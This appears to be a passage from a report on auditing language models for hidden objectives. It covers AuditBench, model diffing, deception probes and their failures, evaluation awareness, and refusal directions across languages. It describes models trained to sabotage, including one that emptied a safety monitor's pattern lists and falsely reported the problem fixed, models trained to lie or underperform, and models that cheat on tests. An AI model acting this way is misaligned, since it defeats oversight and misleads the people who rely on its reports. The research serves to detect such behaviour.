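The white-box average in the first row, 46.9 per cent, includes steering the model towards honesty, which did 11 points worse than chat alone. The other four white-box tools must therefore have averaged about 51 per cent on these models. That is better than the 40.2 per cent for chat alone, but far below the 86.6 per cent for the best black-box tool. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind made much difference.

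The most striking white-box result is for models that are sceptical of AI regulation when someone mentions a specific law. In the blog post, activation oracles raised detection from 0 to 88 per cent in the easiest training configuration. In the current paper, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 14 of 16 with the oracles. SAEs led to 8 successes by revealing features about AI governance, which the agent then followed up in conversation.

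This example is weaker support for interpretability than it appears. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, without access to its activations. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools, so the result may overstate how well all of the tools work. The model that favours Anthropic's staff is a fairer single example. No white-box tool helped with it. When a scaffolded tool made the model write its users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

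### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their output contained information that would reveal the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents often use good tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often started it with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps so much because it does the varied, repetitive work that agents often skip or do badly.

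Noisy tools also distract agents from methods that work. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Petri's results had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the questions to test ideas from Petri. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

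Finally, an agent may have the evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Another model grows more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

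A more capable agent might use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But people also struggle to form the right hypothesis. In the original game, Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy but still didn't work out what it was trying to please. An audit firm that buys a tool because it scored well on its own should therefore test it with the people or agents who will use it.

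### An audit of three saboteurs

AuditBench tests one additional tool at a time, on models built for research. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the copies to hide the sabotage. Two benign models served as controls.

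An automated red-teaming agent examined all five models with the same settings as in a real audit. It produced and scored about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the two benign models. Both benign models had still shown some behaviour that he would have followed up in a real audit.

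The automated agent exposed only one saboteur without his help. The researchers had trained that model on blatant sabotage, which showed in both its average scores and the agent's summary. In one transcript, someone asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported the problem as fixed.

The other two models had learned from examples of subtler sabotage. The agent usually flagged the clear evidence against them in individual transcripts, but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. One of the models had also learned from documents about its own sabotage, and its private reasoning in one transcript mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. He missed an easy clue about the remaining model,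 which continued the prompt "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities.

The audit relied on conversations, prefilling and the models' written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues describe no use of SAEs, probes or other tools that read activations. Developers can inspect written reasoning that outside auditors may not see, but all three models' actions also revealed their misconduct. Careful behavioural testing was therefore enough to detect overt misconduct, at least in this sample of three. The researchers expect much more difficulty with models that conceal their aims, recognise a test, or do slightly worse work than they could.

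The result also depended on the choice of benign models for comparison. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated agent would have picked out every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version.

### Comparing a model with its base version

A company that wants a specialised model usually takes an existing one, the base, and trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. An auditor can often compare a suspect model with its base, which researchers call model diffing. If the bank fine-tuned Gemma 3 to make its lending assistant, an auditor could download the original Gemma 3 and look for what changed. The auditor can compare the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or the probabilities they give to each possible next token.

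*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the weights to find the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its internal representation points in those directions. If the bank's assistant had learned to favour employees of a certain company, that company's name might appear near the top of the list. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares output probabilities to find tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives a higher probability than its base does. It identified tokens related to a hidden training objective even when the relevant examples were mixed with ordinary data, including in cases where an earlier diffing method failed. Auditors can also give the difference in activations between the two models to an existing tool, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) does with activation oracles and the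 logit lens.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on AuditBench. One keeps only the largest single component of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on models trained with documents, but remained close to the baseline on models trained with demonstrations. The other method performed equally well by comparing only output probabilities, without reading activations or weights. It also works without the base model if the auditor substitutes a reference model instructed to behave safely.

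*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that its method did better on AuditBench than every white-box and black-box method it was compared with. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. An auditor must be able to alter the model to use one, but the result is still the model's own statement, which the auditor would have to confirm by testing the behaviour.

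Diffing can only find what changed, so if the original Gemma already treated applicants from some counties differently, the comparison would not reveal it. Diffing also finds harmless changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE-based method with a simpler one in which a language model reads the outputs of both versions. One test model had learned to make a hidden assumption about the user's gender. Both methods reported real differences from the base model, such as changes in how answers were structured, but these were side effects of the training. The assumption itself rarely affected answers to the 1,000 ordinary prompts in the test.

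A difference between a model and its base also does not prove that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a model with its base and found signs of censorship on topics sensitive in China. A similar comparison for Llama 2 found no such signs, which suggests that the effect came from the first model's particular training. But the comparison could not distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of training. That distinction hardly matters if a criterion forbids the behaviour itself, but an auditor applying a criterion that forbids designing a model to discriminate would need documents or testimony about why the developer chose the training data.

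### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, and such behaviours are probably unusually easy to find. The made-up documents in the original game stated the objective outright, whereas a real model might acquire an objective from many scattered influences, without any single text describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Tools that detect this kind of change might miss a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training.

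Implanted behaviours can also be unnaturally hard to find, because researchers train their test models not to reveal them when questioned. A lending model that picked up a bias from old loan records would have no such training, and an auditor might find the bias by running enough matched applications through the model.

A test model may also not behave as its makers intended, in which case an investigator is marked as failing to find a behaviour that the model barely has. AuditBench reports that all 56 of its models show their behaviour more often than the untrained model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 points above that of an untrained model. Only seven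 passed. The other six may still have the behaviour in a weaker form, but some of the failures to find hidden behaviour in AuditBench could be due to the test models.

Direct evidence from natural behaviour is scarce and not encouraging for white-box tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had implanted and looked for their causes by editing the prompts and checking whether the behaviour changed. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools that read activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

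That task differs from an auditing game because the agents already knew which behaviour to explain and the models had not been trained to conceal anything. The conversation may have contained most of the useful information. In the study on censorship, the signal for censorship was much weaker than the signal for secret behaviours that researchers had installed. This is only one kind of case, but it is consistent with the worry that implanted behaviours are easier to find.

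In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and given the milder protection, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger one. Both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours. An auditor who relies on a published success rate should therefore state how the test models acquired their behaviour.

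## What it means when an audit finds nothing

An auditor who searches the lending assistant for a secret instruction and finds none can report that the search found nothing. The bank would prefer to publish a stronger claim, that the assistant has no secret instruction. Whether the auditor can support that claim depends mostly on how often the same search would find a secret instruction in a model that had one. In auditing games, this success rate varied so much, even for the same hidden behaviours, that an auditor can't assume a figure.

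### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose one model in 100 has some hidden property, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The table shows the results when auditors apply this test to 10,000 models, and how they change if its true sensitivity is only 30 per cent.

| | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the property: flagged | 95 | 30 |
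| Models with the property: cleared | 5 | 70 |
| Models without it: flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Models without it: cleared | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| Chance that a flagged model has it | 49% | 23% |
| Chance that a cleared model has it | 0.05% | 0.7% |

Even with the better test, about half of the flagged models don't have the property, so a flag is a reason to investigate further. A clean result from the better test reduces the chance of the property from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. A clean result from the worse test reduces it only to 0.7 per cent. An auditor who believes that the sensitivity is 95 per cent when it is really 30 per cent would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about 14. The auditor would be unlikely to notice the mistake from the results, because both tests clear more than 98 per cent of the models.

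In general, if *p* is the share of models with the property, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that a cleared model has the property is

$$P(\text{property} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The starting figure of one in 100 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for hidden objectives. The conclusion depends heavily on this figure. If the auditor starts from a 50 per cent chance that the property is present, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.8 per cent with the better test and 41 per cent with the worse one. An auditor who doesn't want to defend a starting figure can instead report how much the result changes the odds. A clean result divides the odds by about 20 with the better test and by 1.4 with the worse one.

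The auditor needs to estimate the tool's sensitivity using test models. The estimate applies to the audited model if the tool reads the part of the model where the property would appear and the test cases resemble that model. Research on deception probes shows that sensitivity can change substantially when the test cases differ from the audited model.

### Deception probes outside their training data

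A deception probe is a classifier trained to tell a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones using the model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

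The probe comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to replicate the study and report in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method is supposed to score whole responses. When they corrected this, the probe's detection rate on a set of role-played deceptions fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. In the example above, a sensitivity of 73.2 per cent would leave a cleared model with a 0.27 per cent chance of having the property, about five times the figure for the better test.

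That comparison is loose because the probe scores individual responses, while the auditor has to judge the model as a whole. If a model lies hundreds of times during an audit, there are hundreds of chances to detect a lie. But a false-positive rate of 1 per cent also means about ten false alarms for every thousand honest responses, so the auditor has to decide in advance how many alarms to treat as evidence against the model.

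Cooney and colleagues then tested probes on lies that come from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. They trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and checked each model's written reasoning for signs that it believed the opposite of what it said. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

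The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared. Guessing would give 0.50. The original probe's median was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only about 5 per cent of the lies. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on trained ones.

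The original probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still carried some information about lying, but the threshold no longer separated lies from honest responses. A good AUROC is not enough for an audit, since the auditor has to set the threshold before knowing which responses are lies. Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

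The original probe also performed at chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so, so training was not the only cause of the drop. The probe seems to miss this kind of lie however it arises. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar weakness in probes trained on responses from models instructed to lie about simple facts. With the most data and access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of that kind but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question. More training data usually made performance on these other kinds slightly worse, and access to more layers also made it worse on some of them.

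The worst results, 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, came from models that chose a wrong answer to avoid helping someone who might cause harm. Wrong labels may explain some of that failure. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the Llama examples in the same dataset, it disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34 per cent of the cases labelled as lies. But wrong labels in one dataset can't explain the losses on the other kinds of lie.

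### What the probes had learned

A probe trained on models instructed to lie may have learned to detect the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence of this in Google's Gemma 3 models. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. At the two model sizes where Kumar checked, the probe flagged these examples as reliably as actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. A simpler explanation is that the probe was detecting the prompt, though it could have been detecting an intention to deceive that the model did not carry out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could still distinguish instructions to lie from instructions to be honest when the responses contained no claim that could be true or false.

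Other properties that correlate with truth can mislead a probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets in which the truth conflicts with one of these properties. In the first, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. A probe that flags the true answer as a lie is tracking whether the model followed the formatting rule. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately believes a falsehood, and in the third, earlier examples make the false answer more likely. Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one dataset.

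Better training data may partly fix these failures. Kumar's probes for the largest Gemma 3 model fell to chance when the responses imitated a pirate, a poet or some other unusual speaker. After training on four such styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that passed all three of their tests, although they designed both the probe and the tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of lie could do worse than chance on another, but that probes trained on every kind in the study performed well on all of them.

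A hidden lie may still be of a kind that nobody included in the examples, and probes can transfer badly to such lies. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on role-played deception reached an AUROC of 0.606 at detecting deliberate underperformance on tests, and a method meant to improve transfer raised this only to 0.662. The study used one small Llama model, so other models might give different figures. Anyone who reports an AUROC of 0.99 should at least have to state which lies it comes from.

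### What the tools leave unread

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximately reconstruct a model's activations, and an auditor who reads the features doesn't see what they leave out. An SAE can also miss a signal that simpler measurements detect, as happened with race in Tripathy and Buckmann's study.

Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which SAEs did worse than probes, or even than random baselines, on practical tasks. They also cite work that extends this criticism to using automatically labelled features to detect deception. These comparisons favour probes when the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither. SAEs are the best tool for that kind of open-ended search, but the evidence for them is the weakest.

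Incomplete coverage limits sensitivity. Suppose an SAE has a usable feature for 60 per cent of the hidden properties that a model might have, and an investigator notices the feature in 80 per cent of those cases. The sensitivity is then 48 per cent, and even a perfect investigator couldn't raise it above 60 per cent. Nobody can measure coverage directly, because that would require a full list of the concepts in the model, which is what researchers build SAEs to find. They can estimate it only by planting properties and counting how many have a feature.

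Reading more layers doesn't always help. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC for detecting familiar lies by an average of 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The same information apparently recurs in many layers, so an auditor may not need all of them to detect a lie of that kind. In Mistral, however, detection kept improving with deeper layers.

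Even an audit with full coverage could miss something that a model actively conceals. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that models instructed to deceive caused both white-box and black-box audits to produce confident but wrong conclusions.

### Finding realistic test cases

The most worrying case for an auditor is a model that deceives people to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls this strategic deception and argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. An opossum playing dead and a poker player bluffing both create false beliefs, but the opossum acts on instinct, while the player acts because of what the opponent will think. A detector that works for one kind of deception might not work for the other.

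One example from Smith and colleagues resembles the bank's lending assistant. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded both copies for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this to hide the bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say it would take further investigation to know.

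An auditor checking for discrimination doesn't need to know whether this model is carrying out a plan or only following a habit, but anyone who uses the model to measure how well a tool detects strategic deception has to know. If the model is only following a habit, the tool's success or failure on it may not show how well the tool detects plans.

Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. A model told to act as a dishonest trader may not intend to deceive anyone, and some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true, so that its false statement is no longer a lie. Cooney and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking only whether a model says something it believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, though perhaps not for future ones.

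Cooney and colleagues sketch what a developer would have to show to claim, for example, a less than 5 per cent chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control. One team would build models that lie about such goals, and another would try to detect the lies. The share of lies the second team missed would support a claim about the real model, provided the results carry over to it.

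Cooney and colleagues identify several gaps in this argument, and don't expect that anyone can currently make it in full with high confidence. To prove that a test model is lying, the first team must detect its hidden belief, which biases the test towards detectable lies. A capable model might also recognise that someone is testing the lie detector, and lie more obviously than it would in real use. Finally, the first team has fewer resources than a developer, whose ordinary training might push a model towards undetectable lies harder than the team can.

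A narrower claim is easier to support. The auditor of the lending assistant could take the bank's base model, train several copies with secret instructions to favour certain borrowers, and mix them with clean copies. The share of the altered copies that the audit method detected would be an estimate of its sensitivity to such instructions. If it detected 19 of 20, the bank could reasonably cite a clean result as evidence that nobody had planted a similar instruction in the assistant, but not as evidence that the assistant had no hidden objectives at all.

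### System cards and models that recognise a test

Developers of the most capable models already publish conclusions about hidden properties, partly in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it underwent before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, for the reasons behind the rating.

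The *Risk Report* claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and an assessment of those models. Much of the argument therefore doesn't depend on searching the finished models, which is sensible when it is uncertain how much a search would catch. But the parts are not fully independent. If Anthropic's methods had missed a well-concealed problem in earlier models, its experience with those models would be falsely reassuring too.

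Anthropic has already revised its conclusion once, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. These incidents, rather than a discovery in the models' activations, prompted the revision.

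Internal evidence has a more distinctive role in measuring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without saying so in its answer or written reasoning, and then only its activations could reveal it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes a measurement of this kind in the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

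Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The true rates are higher if the tools often miss awareness, and lower if the judge reads too much into vague readouts. The remaining 57 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts are not necessarily free of awareness, because a score of 2 to 5 can mean weak evidence, or awareness with no visible effect on the model's actions.

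The post's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, an auditor can't tell how to adjust a clean result. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the audit too reassuring, or it might do something harmful because it treats the situation as unreal. An auditor with white-box access could investigate this by steering the model away from its internal signal for "this is a test" and rerunning the scenarios, though steering can have side effects.

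The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, but Anthropic kept the rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but complains that such ratings rest on impressions because no stated rule determines the rating from the test results.

### Reliable detection or an extra layer

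Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, hopes that interpretability could one day reliably detect most problems in models. An audit that found nothing would then be meaningful evidence that a model had no such problems. The nonprofit FAR.AI gives one reason to pursue this in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). A white-box tool uses the model's own representations, so it doesn't need to be as capable as the model it examines. FAR.AI adds that the research is not yet good enough for some of the uses FAR.AI envisions.

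Some evidence on probes suggests that lie detection could improve as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. But this trend covers only lies that models were prompted to tell. The detectors did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell, except for the one that read written reasoning.

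Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, but that it adds a useful layer to other safeguards. His later work with Smith and Chughtai strengthens the case for caution, because without realistic examples of strategic deception, nobody can show that a detector is reliable, even if it is. They still consider a detector with any real signal worth having. Seth and Sankarapu cite a December 2025 post by Nanda and others as part of a shift at Google DeepMind from fully reverse-engineering models to more practical uses of interpretability. They describe Anthropic as the main exception.

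Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it seems, because most problems in models don't involve deception. A tool could fulfil much of Amodei's hope by finding nearly all biases, errors and bad habits, yet still miss the rare model that conceals its aims. Auditors who claim that a model has no hidden objective need a tool that would catch that rare case, and so far the published results on models trained to lie favour Nanda's view.

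How much an extra layer adds depends on whether it catches what the other layers miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60 per cent of models with a hidden objective, and an interpretability tool catches 30 per cent. If the tool also catches 30 per cent of the models that the behavioural tests miss, the two together catch 72 per cent. If it catches only models that the behavioural tests already catch, the total stays at 60 per cent. AuditBench gives reason to worry about such overlap, because its white-box tools helped mainly on models that the best black-box tools already handled well.

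## Audits across languages and cultures

Researchers usually estimate a tool's sensitivity on English text. If the bank offers its lending assistant in Kenya, many applicants will write in Swahili. The auditor can reuse the English estimate only if findings mean the same thing across languages and models, which is premise 4 of the argument for interpretability.

Across languages, the premise can fail in three ways. The model may represent a concept such as harm or ethnicity differently in Swahili than in English. The test prompts may leave out the forms that harm or discrimination takes in Kenya. Or Kenyans and Americans may disagree about what is harmful or unfair. A researcher with access to the activations can study how the model represents a concept, but better prompts have to come from people who know the country. No measurement can settle a disagreement about norms.

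### When a measure means the same in two languages

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with translated questionnaires. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave language models psychological scales in several languages. On a scale about the sources of self-worth, the average score for "God's love" was higher in Arabic than in English by 20.2 per cent of the maximum score. The scores alone don't show whether the models took on a more religious character in Arabic or whether the Arabic questions drew higher answers from models whose character was the same.

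Measurement invariance is the property that an instrument measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, takes its definition from the psychometrician Meredith:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

Here *X* is the score, ξ is the property that the score is meant to measure, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. Cases with the same true amount of the property have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If this condition doesn't hold, comparisons between groups aren't valid.

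A simple model of a score helps to show how invariance can fail:

$$X = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\xi + \text{noise}.$$

The intercept τ is the score when the property is absent, and the loading λ is how strongly the score responds to the property. Strong invariance requires both to be equal in all groups, while metric invariance requires only equal loadings.

Suppose a measure of a model's internal reaction to harmful requests averages 2 on harmless English prompts and 8 on harmful ones, so the auditor sets an alarm threshold of 5. In a second language, the averages are −2 and 4. The gap is still 6 points, but the alarm will miss most harmful prompts until the auditor lowers the threshold. In a third language, the averages are 2 and 2.5. The measure barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language, so a new threshold would help little.

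In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested how well the statistical properties of maths problems carry over between languages, using the results of 102 language models on 250 problems set in 11 languages. They estimated each problem's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then measured how similar the rankings of the problems were across languages, on a scale from about 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only about 0.19 for discrimination. Discrimination corresponds to the loading λ, so the quantity that metric invariance depends on transferred less well than difficulty did.

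Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular problems rather than to whole languages, although Swahili was an outlier on both of their benchmarks. An auditor should therefore check translated prompts individually. If a test is harder in Swahili overall, the auditor should check whether any prompt became harder or easier than the overall shift would predict, a discrepancy psychometricians call differential item functioning.

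Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, the political scientist Welzel rejects it for his own index of "emancipative values". That index fails the test across countries even in surveys of people, except for its questions on pro-choice attitudes. It would be odd to hold a model's activations to a standard that human surveys don't meet. But the result of a pass-or-fail audit depends on the threshold, so the auditor needs to at least set and check a threshold for each language.

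### Is the refusal direction universal?

Refusal is the internal measure that has been studied most across languages. Researchers average a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They call the difference the refusal direction because interfering with it changes how often the model refuses. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tested several model families. Intervening on the English direction weakened refusals in every language tested, and directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. An auditor might conclude that a measure of refusal built in English works in any language.

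The title restricts the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. Yoruba was the exception, as Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9 per cent in English. The boundary is not very sharp. Wang and colleagues marked compliance above 10 per cent as high, but Qwen2.5-7B exceeded that in German, Chinese and Thai. Before computing each direction, they removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. That makes sense in a study of refusal, but an auditor most needs to know about those prompts.

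Wang and colleagues found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, and think this explains why harmful requests succeed more often in other languages. But their separation score does not reliably predict behaviour. In Llama, the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), so an auditor relying on it would have judged German the riskier language, yet the model complied with harmful prompts less often in German (3.5 per cent) than in Yoruba.

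Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few computational resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7 per cent of the harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. The refusal directions from English and Belarusian affected refusals in the other languages too, though the Belarusian one had little effect in Bashkir. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal directions is a matter of degree.

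The Bashkir results suggest that an auditor who compares directions at only one layer may report that a signal is missing when it is present at another layer. At layer 30, which was chosen for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet interfering with the English direction removed about 80 per cent of the few refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25.

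### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline, and translated it by machine into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and then wrote a second, culturally adapted version of the prompts. The researchers compared each language's harmful-minus-harmless difference with the English refusal direction at layer 16 of three models. Their main measure is

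$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%,$$

where *r*<sub>en</sub> is the English direction and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> the difference in language ℓ. The dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The measure is 100 per cent if the two differences are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the second points partly backwards.

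For literal translations in Llama, the retained component is 27 per cent in Swahili (4.73/17.32) and −1.6 per cent in Hausa (−0.24/15.23). In Hausa, moving from harmless to harmful prompts therefore shifts Llama's activations very slightly away from the direction that accompanies refusal in English.

| Retained component, literal prompts | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
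| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retains more than 10 per cent, and the same holds for the adapted prompts. The retained component is the cosine of the angle between the differences multiplied by their relative length. For Swahili in Llama, the difference points in a different direction from the English one (cosine 0.46) and is about 0.59 times as long, so the retained component is 0.46 × 0.59, or about 27 per cent.

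Oppong and colleagues infer that the models represent harmful content in these languages but do not connect it to their refusal mechanism. The choice of harmless prompts weakens this inference. The English ones came from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a parallel English-Twi corpus, and the rest from general instruction datasets. The Twi difference therefore reflects the type of text as well as whether it is harmful, so it could point away from the English direction even if the model treated harm the same way in both languages. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by translating one set of harmless prompts into every language.

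The mismatch may also explain why literal and adapted prompts produced nearly the same direction within each language, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts, and if that average is far from all the harmful prompts, the results will be nearly parallel whatever the harmful prompts contain. The choice of layer adds further uncertainty because the signal moved so far in Bashkir and Tajik.

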